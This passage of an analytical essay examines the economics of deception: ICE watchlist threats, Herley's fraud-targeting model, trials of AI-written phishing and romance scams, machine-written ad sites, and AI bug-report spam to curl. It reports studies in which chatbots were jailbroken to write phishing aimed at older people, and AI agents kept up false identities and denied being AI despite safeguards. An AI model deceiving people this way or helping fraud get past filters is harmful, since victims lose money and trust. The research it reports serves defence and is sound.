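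Agents who use the threat of a watchlist against someone filming them do not need software to choose the target, because they can see who is holding a camera. The threat works if that person believes it. When an agent holds a phone up to her face, she cannot tell whether he is searching 200 million images, taking an ordinary photograph or pretending. The government says agents at the Home Depot took photographs and videos, which would not have required face recognition.

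The threat could deter people even if no list existed. The complaint argues that if the department's denials are true, its agents were lying about watchlists to intimidate people. Hilton had the same reason to leave home that night whether or not the agent was lying. The agent had also tied the threat to her coming back, so she could lower her risk at once by staying away, unlike most people on Pasco County's list.

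Some warnings do need accurate information. McCray Jones describes an agent who addressed a Minneapolis observer by name although they had never met. A wrong name would have shown her that he was guessing. Leading the woman in Westbrook to a stranger's house would have failed in the same way. But agents can often get an address from a license plate, so even this tactic gives ICE little reason to pay for better face recognition.

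| What agents do with the information | What has to be right | What a mistake costs the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whom to detain | Identity and immigration status | Staff time, a detention place, perhaps a lawsuit or a missed arrest |
| Threaten an observer with a watchlist | Nothing, as long as she believes it | Nothing at the time |
| Call her by name or lead her home | Her name or address | The threat loses its force |

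These mistakes can harm people other than the observer. The complaint quotes an agent who told an observer in a car that the vehicle's "registered owner" would have "fun trying to travel," but the owner may be the driver's mother. If the app returns a stranger's name and an agent files a report under it, border officers may stop someone who has never filmed an arrest. The observer has still heard the threat, and the agency may never learn that it has the wrong person on file. Observers might eventually notice that they can travel without trouble, which would weaken the threat, but that could take years.

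### Whether intimidation was the aim

Agents can have ordinary reasons to identify people at an arrest. Assaulting or obstructing an officer is a crime, and ICE needs the right name to investigate it. An official who helped oversee the Maine operation wrote that the agents at the Home Depot felt observers were encroaching on them. He wrote that a driver who ignored stoplights had followed them earlier, and that they took pictures in case they needed to investigate further. A 2019 DHS policy forbids agents from targeting people for exercising First Amendment rights. The plaintiffs acknowledge in their motion that a senior official told agents before the operation to let the public exercise those rights.

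One way to test these explanations is to look at what agents did with the information. An investigator who suspects a crime would normally record it and look into it, and has little reason to tell the suspect that she is on a list. Telling her makes more sense if the agent wants her to leave, and he doesn't need a record for that. The government says that nobody put Hilton or Fagan in a database or investigated them, which supports its denial but also makes investigation a poor explanation for the threats. The record on Williams could support either explanation, depending on what the agent wrote. He may have been doing his job if he recorded an act of obstruction, but not if he recorded only that Williams was protesting, even professionally, because that is not a crime.

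ICE had instructed agents to give people who interfered one warning and then arrest them. An agent giving that kind of warning tells someone to step back or move her car, but a warning about "coming to things like this" also covers filming from a legal distance.

To show that the department wanted agents to frighten observers, the plaintiffs would need evidence of orders, training or a consistent failure to punish agents who did so. In March, ICE said it was considering discipline and had told the officers not to make such statements again. According to the October motion, nobody was disciplined, and in June an agent led Hilton to the address on her driver's license and stopped outside. If the judge accepts that account, the command center's message and the official witness's testimony, it will be hard to argue that a few agents acted on their own.

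Public statements by the department's leaders are weaker evidence. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, said in July 2025 that violence against agents included "videotaping them" during operations. Someone who believes that may sincerely think discouraging cameras protects officers, even while intending to intimidate the people filming. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) describes a separate case in which a federal judge concluded that Noem and the former attorney general, Pam Bondi, had likely violated the First Amendment by pressing Facebook and Apple to remove a group and an app about ICE's public activities. That preliminary decision suggests that officials wanted to limit what people publish about agents, but it did not concern face scans or Maine.

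The agents who threatened Hilton and Fagan probably meant to frighten them, since the threats had little other use. If so, the agents wanted the harm, whether or not they cared about the app's accuracy. Their superiors may have wanted it too, or may not have cared enough to stop it. Outsiders cannot yet check much of the evidence about the superiors' motives. Many of the filings are sealed or heavily redacted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026), and the Press Herald asked the court on October 23 to open them.

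## Fraud by bulk message

Unlike the immigration agents in Maine, who could see whom they wanted to frighten, a fraudster who writes to strangers has to guess which of them will pay, and some of his wrong guesses cost him money.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), by a Microsoft researcher, starts with a puzzle about the emails that promise a stranger a share of a hidden fortune. The scammers invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes, so they could easily invent a location too. Yet 51 percent of the emails on a website that collects them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 percent named some other West African country. By then people associated Nigeria so closely with this fraud that Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed the country's name.

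Herley argues that the fraudster is better off when most people laugh at the email and delete it. Sending it costs him almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes up his time. If someone writes back for three weeks, then asks a sister for advice and backs out, he has wasted three weeks of work. An absurd email attracts fewer people like that than a believable one would, because those who answer it are mostly people who will believe the rest of the story too. He therefore makes more money even though he finds fewer victims.

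*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, responds to Herley with earlier research in which the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers. This is a fair objection to his picture of the ideal victim as extremely gullible. It weakens his model less, because the model requires only that some people are more likely to pay than others and that the email helps separate them. A bigger weakness is that Herley had no evidence from fraudsters about why they chose the wording, and they may have copied a script that worked.

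### When an approach pays

Herley calls a person *viable* if pursuing them would end in a payment. Let d be the share of viable people in a population, G the fraudster's net gain from a viable person, and C his cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Someone who never pays is a false positive for the fraudster, so C is his cost per error.

If he pursues N people at random, he gains d × N × G from those who pay and loses (1 − d) × N × C on the rest. He comes out ahead when

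d × G > (1 − d) × C

which is the same as

d > C/(G + C)

If 1 percent of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs. Few frauds that depend on long conversations reliably earn that much, so the fraudster has to be selective. The same formula gives a cutoff for each person, with that person's chance of paying in place of d. If a victim hands over $1,000 and each conversation takes $100 of labor, G is $900 and the cutoff is 100/1,000, or 10 percent. He should drop anyone whose chance looks lower, even though a few of them would have paid.

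Later interviews suggest that large fraud operations do sort people like this. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates hold trafficked workers and make them defraud strangers online. Workers had to learn about a target's job, family and investments in the first few conversations, and their team then decided whether to continue. The teams dropped targets who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts.

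So fraudsters do care about some errors. They lose almost nothing by sending a clumsy message, but they lose a lot by spending a month in conversation with someone who never pays, and they work hard to avoid it. They have no such reason to avoid errors that harm only the other person. A woman who confides in an invented boyfriend for a month and never sends money has lost the month too, and probably some of her trust in people, but C includes only the fraudster's loss.

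Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, gave his credit card details to a fraudster who claimed he owed delivery fees for a package. His bank blocked the $200 charge, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). In Herley's terms, this was a failed attempt because the fraudster fooled Gan but could not get the money.

### What cheaper conversation changes

If AI writes the fraudster's half of the conversation and the cost falls from $100 to $10, the gain from a victim rises to $990 and the threshold falls to 10/1,000, or 1 percent. Everyone whose chance of paying is between 1 and 10 percent becomes worth pursuing.

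The number of people that adds depends on how well the fraudster can judge them. In Herley's main example, the fraudster scores people on what he knows about them, and a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90 percent of the time. The table applies that example to a million people, of whom 10,000 would pay if pursued. The dollar amounts are invented.

| | Conversation costs $100 | Conversation costs $10 |
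|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of payment worth pursuing | 10% | 1% |
| Victims who pay | 3,400 | 8,180 |
| People pursued who never pay | About 12,900 | About 180,200 |
| Fraudster's profit | About $1.8 million | About $6.3 million |

The number of victims rises 2.4 times, while the number of people the fraudster pursues without success rises 14 times, from 79 percent of everyone he talks to to 96 percent. He judges people as well as before but has less reason to be choosy. A tool that spared him 1,000 wasted conversations used to be worth $100,000 to him and is now worth $10,000.

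Nobody knows the true values of d, G and C, and Herley calls the published estimates of fraudsters' earnings little better than speculation. But the direction of the change does not depend on these values. As long as the fraudster's ability to judge people stays the same, he pursues more people of both kinds when C falls relative to G.

Cheap conversation also makes fraud less risky for the attacker. Herley describes one who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. With $10,000 he can afford 500 attempts, and the chance that he runs out of money before finding a victim is about 60 percent. If an attempt costs $2, the same money pays for 5,000 attempts, and the chance of finding no victim falls below 1 percent. Fraudsters with little capital could then try schemes that used to be too risky for them.

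One of Herley's proposed defenses also becomes weaker. He suggested giving fraudsters more false positives, meaning plausible targets who will never pay. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already do this by hand, drawing fraudsters into pointless correspondence. This tactic hurts a fraudster who has to type the replies much more than one who pays a few cents for them.

### Tests of AI-written phishing

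The model assumes that AI lowers the cost of deceiving people without making the deception less effective. In an early trial, AI-written phishing emails were less effective than emails that people had designed by an expert method. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30 to 44 percent of recipients clicked on a link in emails written by a GPT model, compared with 69 to 79 percent for the expert-method emails and 19 to 28 percent for generic phishing.

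A year later the gap between AI and human experts had closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The first group received an ordinary phishing email, and 12 percent clicked. Everyone in the second received the same email, written by human experts, and 54 percent clicked. The third received individual emails from an AI system that had looked each person up online, and 54 percent clicked. The fourth received AI-written emails that a person had corrected, and the rate was only slightly higher, at 56 percent.

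Each group had about 25 people, so one more click moves a result by four percentage points. That is too imprecise to show that AI matches experts, though the trial is much better evidence that tailored emails get more clicks than generic ones. The experts also had an easy version of the task, because the recipients were students and academics, and one invitation to join a research project suited almost all of them.

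The costs differed far more than the click rates did. A person took about 34 minutes to research a target and write the email, while the AI did both for roughly four cents. Heiding and Lermen's team estimated what each email would earn, assuming that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment and that the average payment is $136. The table gives their estimate per email for someone who could otherwise earn the average Russian wage.

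| | Email by human experts | Email by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Expected revenue | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Labor and other costs | $2.74 | $0.14 |
| Expected profit | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

On these assumptions, phishing by hand pays worse than an ordinary job. Phishing with AI pays better, and after about 10,200 targets it also covers the researchers' estimated $16,120 cost of building the system. The profit estimates are probably too high, because the 2.35 percent comes from legitimate online marketing and, as the researchers acknowledge, the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. That time is a large part of what Herley's fraudster is trying to save.

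Students may be unusually willing to click on an offer of research work. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested older people with the help of the Reuters reporters. The reporters had five chatbots write several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most convincing. The team sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Twelve of the volunteers, or 11 percent, clicked.

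The 11 percent figure has appeared next to a benchmark from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients found that 5.8 percent of their test emails fooled employees. But 11 percent is the share of people who were fooled, and most of them received more than one email. The rate per email is 12 out of 268, or 4.5 percent, which is slightly below the benchmark. The test had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AI did better or worse than a human fraudster would have. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them careful, while choosing the best nine emails would have raised the rate. The test does show that ordinary chatbots can write emails that fool some older people.

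Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which collected ratings instead of counting clicks, found AI-written messages less suspicious than real phishing messages aimed at particular people. But people asked to judge an email probably read it more carefully than people clearing their inboxes, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often such messages succeed in practice.

### Automated romance fraud

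Phishing experiments mostly end when the target clicks a link. In romance fraud, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming a stranger's friend or partner, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Nearly all of this work is conversation, so automating conversation should make the most difference here.

Gressel and colleagues mapped one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 percent did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, largely from scripts. The researchers also asked about AI from late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers used it to translate, polish their writing and draft replies.

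None of the interviewees described an AI running the whole fraud. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model billed by the message. Their labor is cheap because the syndicate does not compensate them for the harm it does them, just as it does not compensate its targets. Gressel and colleagues expect automation to spread as models get cheaper and as police raids make compounds harder to run.

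The researchers ran a seven-day trial to see whether AI could do the trust-building. They told volunteers to expect text conversations with two people in a study of how relationships form online. One of the two was actually an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced with stronger models. Both partners followed an agenda adapted from real scam playbooks but kept the conversation friendly and free of romance. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46 percent) did so for the AI and about four (18 percent) for the human. Participants also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages.

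The difference is large, but much of it may be due to the human partners. They were people from the university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their jobs. A worker in a compound has months of practice and faces violence if he misses his quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The trial does show that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week with people who do not suspect it, and that some of them will then agree to install a free app when it asks. That is a much smaller request than asking them to hand over their savings.

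Syndicates are careful about where they use AI. Across all 145 interviews, people said that senior specialists take over when it is time to get the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of preparation. A hospital or bank might likewise use AI for routine work and keep people on decisions where an error would be serious, but the syndicates' caution protects a fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to trust AI with important tasks only after it has proved reliable on lesser ones, and the syndicates appear to be doing this.

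### How much of the loss involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from internet crime at $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of the total, including $929 million from romance fraud. The bureau also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses.

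Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims lose large sums to these scams with or without AI, which may explain why the average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. AARP, which represents older Americans, reports that people aged 60 and over lost $352 million of the AI-related total. That is 39 percent, close to their 37 percent share of all losses, so there is no sign in these figures that AI has shifted fraud toward older people.

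The count covers complaints that mention AI, and the FBI says it may be too low. Victims might notice an odd video call, but fluent text is harder to recognize as AI-written. If every worker in a compound uses ChatGPT, many victims who never mentioned AI must have read text it wrote. But a fraud in which AI corrected the grammar might have worked without it. The $893 million is a better measure of how often victims noticed AI than of how much they lost because of it.

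Most fraud also goes unreported. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a record $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The total is so uncertain that official statistics cannot yet confirm or refute the prediction that cheaper conversation leads to more fraud.

### Why refusal is a defect to a fraudster

A fraudster sees a model's refusal to write a fraudulent message as a fault in the product. He wants a model that follows instructions, stays in character and remembers what a target said last week about her daughter. Developers build those abilities for honest customers, but he benefits too. The only thing he would pay developers to remove is the model's restraint, so his feedback as a customer pushes in the opposite direction from the one the commercial argument predicts.

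Fraudsters are presumably a small part of the market, and a large developer can afford to lose their business. OpenAI and Anthropic told Reuters that they ban people who use their models for fraud, and Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. Refusals pose a harder problem because honest customers dislike them too, and an honest request for a persuasive email can look just like a fraudster's.

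A developer deciding what to refuse therefore has to sort people by something it cannot see, much as Herley's fraudster does. Suppose customers ask for a million persuasive emails and 1 percent of the requests come from fraudsters. A filter that stops 90 percent of the fraudulent requests and 5 percent of the honest ones will block 9,000 fraudulent emails and 49,500 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance appears whenever honest users greatly outnumber fraudsters. Honest customers whose requests are blocked can complain or switch to a competitor. The people the fraudulent emails would have reached are third parties, and most would never learn which model had generated the emails.

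Two people who worked on safety at OpenAI described this pressure to Reuters, in the investigation that Carrier Management reprinted. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher, said that the company with the fewest restrictions has an edge in attracting users. Dave Willner, who led the company's trust and safety team, said that to stay competitive, AI companies have to balance refusing too much against refusing too little. Neither named a safeguard that a company had weakened to keep customers, so their remarks are evidence of an incentive but not of how far any company has acted on it.

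Publicity can give an operator a reason to fix errors. Google retrained its Gemini chatbot after the reporters said it had helped them plan their test scam. The company had something to lose once the failure was about to appear in the news, but the complaint came from journalists, not a customer. The law added little pressure when Reuters investigated in 2025. American rules on AI fraud generally applied to the perpetrators, and a new Texas law on AI-assisted financial scams did not make the technology's providers liable.

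Romance fraud is even harder to refuse because each message is harmless by itself. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-fraud conversations through three widely used safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. A message asking about someone's day is fraudulent only if the sender's identity is fake, which a filter cannot detect from the wording. The models in the trial also denied being AI when told to, despite safeguards meant to make them disclose it. A developer could train them to refuse such instructions, but would have to allow for legitimate uses by novelists, game designers and companies whose chatbots have human names.

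A fraudster who does meet a refusal can try a different service or run an open-weight model on his own machines, and he is unlikely to be caught either way. If he moves from one paid service to another, his money goes to the developer whose model refused him less.

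## Spam and web pages written by machine for advertising money

A spammer who advertises a website doesn't have to talk to anyone, so he loses only the cost of sending when a message reaches the wrong person, whereas a romance fraudster loses weeks when he courts someone who never pays. Spammers worked this way long before generative AI, and one group of computer scientists measured the results from inside a live campaign.

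### Twenty-eight sales from 348 million emails

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, studied Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's owners sent orders through a middle layer of infected machines to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which joined the middle layer, and altered the orders passing through them. The spam still went to the same people, but its links now led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message at checkout. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

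| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, over 26 days | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The pharmacy emails that Kanich and colleagues tracked on the Storm network drew 28 orders, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Those orders would have brought in $2,731.88, about $7.90 per million emails, while spam services reportedly charged almost $80 per million. Anyone who hired such a service would have lost money. The researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves, so their main cost was the pay of a few programmers. The researchers' machines handled about 1.5 percent of the network, which suggests that the whole campaign took in roughly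 $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small number to extrapolate from.

The spammers would have saved almost nothing by using a better address list to skip half the people who would never buy, because they already owned the network. If they had been paying $80 per million emails, they would have saved about $13,900. They also had little reason to tell the truth about the pills, unless they hoped that some of the 28 buyers would order again.

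### How a page earns money

Websites full of machine-written articles also depend on huge volume and tiny returns, but their money comes from advertisers. When someone opens a page, software offers the page's ad space on an exchange, an automated marketplace where advertisers' software bids to show that person an ad. The winner pays a price set per thousand views. Middlemen take fees, and the site's owner gets the rest. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade group, found in a 2023 study that transaction costs took 29 percent of each advertising dollar, and ANA (2026) put the share at 27.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

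NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps a running tally called *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), which reports that ad exchanges deliver ads without regard to a site's quality. In October 2025 a machine-written site called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer, although Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard (2026) found ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large brands on the story.

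One group of operators accidentally published its instructions to the AI. Researchers at DoubleVerify, a company that checks where online ads appear, found them in the code of a network of more than 200 sites, which they named AutoBait. *DV Exclusive* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) reproduces the instructions. For its slide-show articles, the group wanted the most shocking points first, strong emotion in every paragraph and "something they haven't heard before" for readers. Its sample headlines describe medical symptoms, such as "A sore that won't heal." The group didn't ask for the claims in these articles to be true, and a model that has to produce dozens of surprising warning signs will probably invent some. The group did ask for accurate questions in its trivia quizzes, perhaps because players notice wrong answers.

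The profit from one article is

V × (a × p − t) − K

Here V is the number of visitors, a is the number of ads each visitor sees, p is what the site's owner receives per ad, t is the cost of attracting a visitor, and K is the cost of producing the article. AutoBait's K was about 4 cents a slide, or $2.24 for its longest articles, which had 56 slides. Each slide could carry eight ads. Nagornov and colleagues treat nearly all the revenue beyond production costs as profit, but this leaves out t. Some in the industry call such sites "made for arbitrage" because many buy visitors cheaply through ads of their own, then show those visitors more valuable ads.

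The figures in this example are invented, apart from the production cost. Suppose a visitor sees 80 ads while viewing ten slides. If advertisers pay $1 per thousand views and middlemen keep 30 percent, the visitor brings in 5.6 cents. If attracting her costs 3 cents, 2.6 cents are left. Suppose also that the owner could pay someone $20 to spend an hour checking the article.

| | Unchecked article | Checked article |
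|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $2.24 | $22.24 |
| Visitors needed to break even | 87 | 856 |
| Profit from 1,000 visitors | $23.76 | $3.76 |

Whether an article is true affects profit only if it changes one of the quantities in the formula. In this example, checking the article pays for itself if it attracts about 770 visitors beyond the 1,000 it would otherwise have had.

Few operators can expect that, because most of their visitors are not regular readers. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) used a panel of 20,000 French internet users to measure traffic to about 230 of these sites. In 77 percent of visits, the person had been on a Google site immediately before. Visitors spent an average of 25 seconds on a page, compared with 68 seconds on ordinary news sites. Some operators also get visitors who were looking for someone else's work. AutoBait took over lapsed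 web addresses, including one tied to a financial blogger who had died, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

An error can even increase traffic. Jean-Marc Manach, the investigative journalist who worked on the French study, told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site promoted by Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. He believes readers spent longer on the site's deceptive articles because they were scrutinizing them and writing complaints, and that Google's software counted the extra time as interest. If he is right, the operators profited from their errors, but this is an informed guess because outsiders cannot see how Google ranks articles. The earnings also look exceptional. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are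 fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports DoubleVerify's estimate that another network of advertising sites might make a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

### How many such sites exist

NewsGuard counted 49 AI-generated news sites in April 2023, 1,121 in November 2024, 3,006 in March 2026 and 3,749 by July 2026. Some of this growth reflects better detection. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how analysts made the first count by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce. That method works best when operators are too careless to edit their text. NewsGuard now uses detection software and has analysts check the results.

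The March total also includes 358 sites that NewsGuard links to a pro-Russian propaganda operation, whose owners want to mislead people whether or not advertisers pay. NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, which gives it a reason to stress how fast the problem is growing. In March it reported 300 to 500 new sites a month, but its July total implies fewer than 200 a month, unless the July total was already out of date.

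Manach has found more than 15,000 sites in French alone, four times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. He includes sites that are only partly machine-written, as well as large groups of sites that exist to link to other sites and raise their position in search results, which is a second way to make money. He doesn't trust detection software, so he looks at who owns a site, whether its journalists exist and how many articles they supposedly write. He estimates that fewer than 300 operators launched more than three quarters of the sites.

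The audience is large but spends little time on the sites. About 15.7 million people, a quarter of the French population, visited at least one of the sites in Krug and Manach's study in October 2025, and Manach puts the figure for April 2026 at 23 million. On a typical day, each visitor spent 75 seconds on them in total. Manach and NewsGuard count sites that use AI to write articles, but they don't measure how many of the articles are false. A machine-written summary of a real news story may be accurate, even if it is plagiarized.

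### A newspaper with readers to lose

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page summer guide with a list of 15 recommended books, only five of which existed. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reported that one of the fake books was *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. A freelancer had produced the list with AI and did not check it. King Features, which supplies content to newspapers, sold the guide to the Sun-Times, and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer also carried the list.

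Readers noticed, and the story became national news within days. The Sun-Times told subscribers it would not charge them for the edition. It replaced the guide in its electronic edition with a letter from Melissa Bell, the chief executive of the paper's owner, and King Features dropped the freelancer, according to eWeek. The newsroom's union said its members were "horrified by this slop syndication." In a May 29 apology quoted in Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, Bell wrote that the paper had become "the poster child" for what could go wrong with AI.

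On an AutoBait page, an invented novel would have earned as much from advertisers as a real one. The Sun-Times made the same kind of error, but its subscribers knew whom to blame and could cancel. It is unclear how many did, if any, but the paper gave up revenue and its managers had to spend time fixing the problem.

The Sun-Times's response to the error fits the commercial argument well, but its earlier conduct does not. A spokesman said that nobody at the company had reviewed the guide, and that it had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features because it assumed King Features did. In *68 posts tagged “ai-misuse”*, Willison quotes the spokesman's promise that the paper would now require its own editors to oversee such material. The paper had readers to lose all along, but it started checking only after a public embarrassment. The human editing it then added does not make the AI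 more accurate for anyone else.

The errors also made extra work for librarians, whom the paper does not compensate. Library users asked for the invented books, and one librarian described the requests in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*.

A publication's good reputation protects readers only while its owner wants to keep it. The Sun-Times has reason to keep its reputation because it expects to sell papers to the same people next year. But a company that buys a struggling publication can profit from readers' trust until it runs out. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought several, including *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, and filled them with AI articles under the names of invented experts.

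### What filters change

An operator with no loyal readers still depends on other companies. Mail providers can block spam, search engines can stop sending visitors, and advertisers can refuse to pay. In principle, these companies could give operators a reason to fix errors, even though readers don't.

Mail providers filter spam very effectively. In the Storm study, about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails sent to the researchers' Gmail test accounts reached the inbox, compared with about 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. But Kanich and colleagues describe how spammers had adapted to earlier defenses. When providers blocked computers known for spam, spammers switched to networks of hijacked machines. When filters began to recognize the text, spammers wrote software that varied the wording of every message. They also sent more messages, and none of these changes required them to be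 more honest about what they sold. Filtering can still make spam unprofitable, and the researchers thought Storm's margins might be thin enough for new defenses to do so.

Advertisers have probably reduced the money available to such sites. In the ANA's 2023 study, sites made for advertising received 15 percent of participants' spending and 21 percent of ad views. Several exchanges then began blocking them, according to Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*. ANA (2025) reported that the share of spending had fallen to 0.39 percent by late 2025. It rose to 1.1 percent in early 2026, and the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) describes AI slop, the common term for careless machine-written content, as a growing part of the problem. The advertisers in the ANA's measurements probably watch their spending more closely than most.

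But advertisers mostly use these tools to avoid waste and embarrassment. NewsGuard lists a site if much of its content comes from AI, it does not clearly disclose this, and readers would assume that people wrote it. Accuracy is not one of the criteria, so a site full of accurate articles could be listed, and one full of false articles could get off the list by adding a clear notice that AI wrote them.

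Google prohibits "site reputation abuse," in which a publisher lets another company use its good name to attract search traffic. One Man and His Blog's *How publications get sloppy* (2024) applies the term to AdVon, a company that supplied publishers with very poor product reviews. The rule concerns the misuse of a publisher's standing, so a false article by the publisher's own staff would not break it.

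Google's enforcement has also been uneven. Manach found that in the summer of 2025 almost 20 percent of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated. While Harrison Dupré and Christian were investigating Brown Brothers Media, Google gave them a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That appeared to change after they published in September 2026, and Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing, at least for a time. Before the 2026 elections, however, Google's products avoided promoting a group of political sites posing as local news, while ChatGPT used them in its answers (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*), so an operator that one company shuts out may still find visitors through another.

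An operator facing a filter can make its content more accurate, disguise it or give up, and will normally choose the cheapest option. In the earlier example, checking an article costs $20, while having a model reword it costs a few cents. The operator will therefore normally disguise the content unless the filter tests whether the claims are true, which is much harder to automate than looking for copied text or suspicious authors. Manach has seen operators paraphrase stolen articles to avoid accusations of duplicating content. Others publish several versions of one story to improve their chances on Discover, or create LinkedIn profiles for invented journalists. AutoBait's operators told their image model that pictures must not look AI-generated, which could help the pictures get past both readers and filters.

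Screening by hand can lead spammers to write better applications without improving what they post afterward. Kyle Kingsbury, who helps run a small online community, wrote in July 2025 that he suspected a marketing campaign of using a language model to study the forum and write a plausible application for an account. The application was better written than ordinary spam because a person was going to read it, but once accepted, the account posted spam links to the company's reports. Kingsbury said he had neither the time nor the emotional energy to keep screening such applications, and wrongly rejecting an applicant shuts a real person out of the community.

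## Unwanted AI bug reports and code in open-source projects

Kingsbury could reject a spammer's application once he had read it. A report of a security flaw takes longer to judge, because someone who knows the code has to check whether the flaw exists. If the report is false, the recipients have wasted hours, and the sender has lost almost nothing.

Open-source projects are easy targets for such reports because they publish their code and let anyone report a problem or propose a change. Maintainers, who run a project and decide what to accept, are often volunteers. One of the most widely used projects is curl, a tool for transferring files over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A real flaw in curl could do a lot of damage, so he and his colleagues feel obliged to look into what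 people send them.

### Why senders did not check

In April 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, a program that pays people who find security flaws. HackerOne, a company that handles such reports for software makers, hosted it. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the program had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. That is roughly $1,150 per vulnerability. The project did not pay for false reports, but it did not charge people for submitting them either.

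CoClaw cites a July 2025 post in which Stenberg wrote that checking a report typically took three or four of the security team's seven members 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or about six using the midpoints of both ranges.

Suppose an AI tool gives someone 100 suspected flaws in curl, and five are real. Writing up each suspected flaw costs him $2, and testing one takes an hour of his time, which he values at $30. These figures are invented, but the reward and the six hours of checking come from curl's experience.

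| | Sends all 100 | Tests first, sends the 5 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | $5,750 | $5,750 |
| Sender's costs | $200 | $3,200 |
| Sender's profit | $5,550 | $2,550 |
| Maintainers' time | About 600 hours | About 30 hours |

Testing would save the maintainers 570 hours, but it would cost the sender $3,000 and bring him no extra reward. He would welcome a tool that found more real flaws, since those earn rewards. He has no reason to weed out the false ones, because each might still earn a reward and he loses nothing if it is rejected. Even if only one report in 500 were valid, the average reward would be $2.30 per report, slightly more than the $2 it costs to send.

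A fee of about $32 per report would make testing worthwhile in this example, because testing would save the sender the fee on 95 false reports. People kept suggesting a fee to Stenberg, but he rejected the idea. He thought international payments and disputed charges would make more work for the project, and that a fee would put off some people with real flaws to report.

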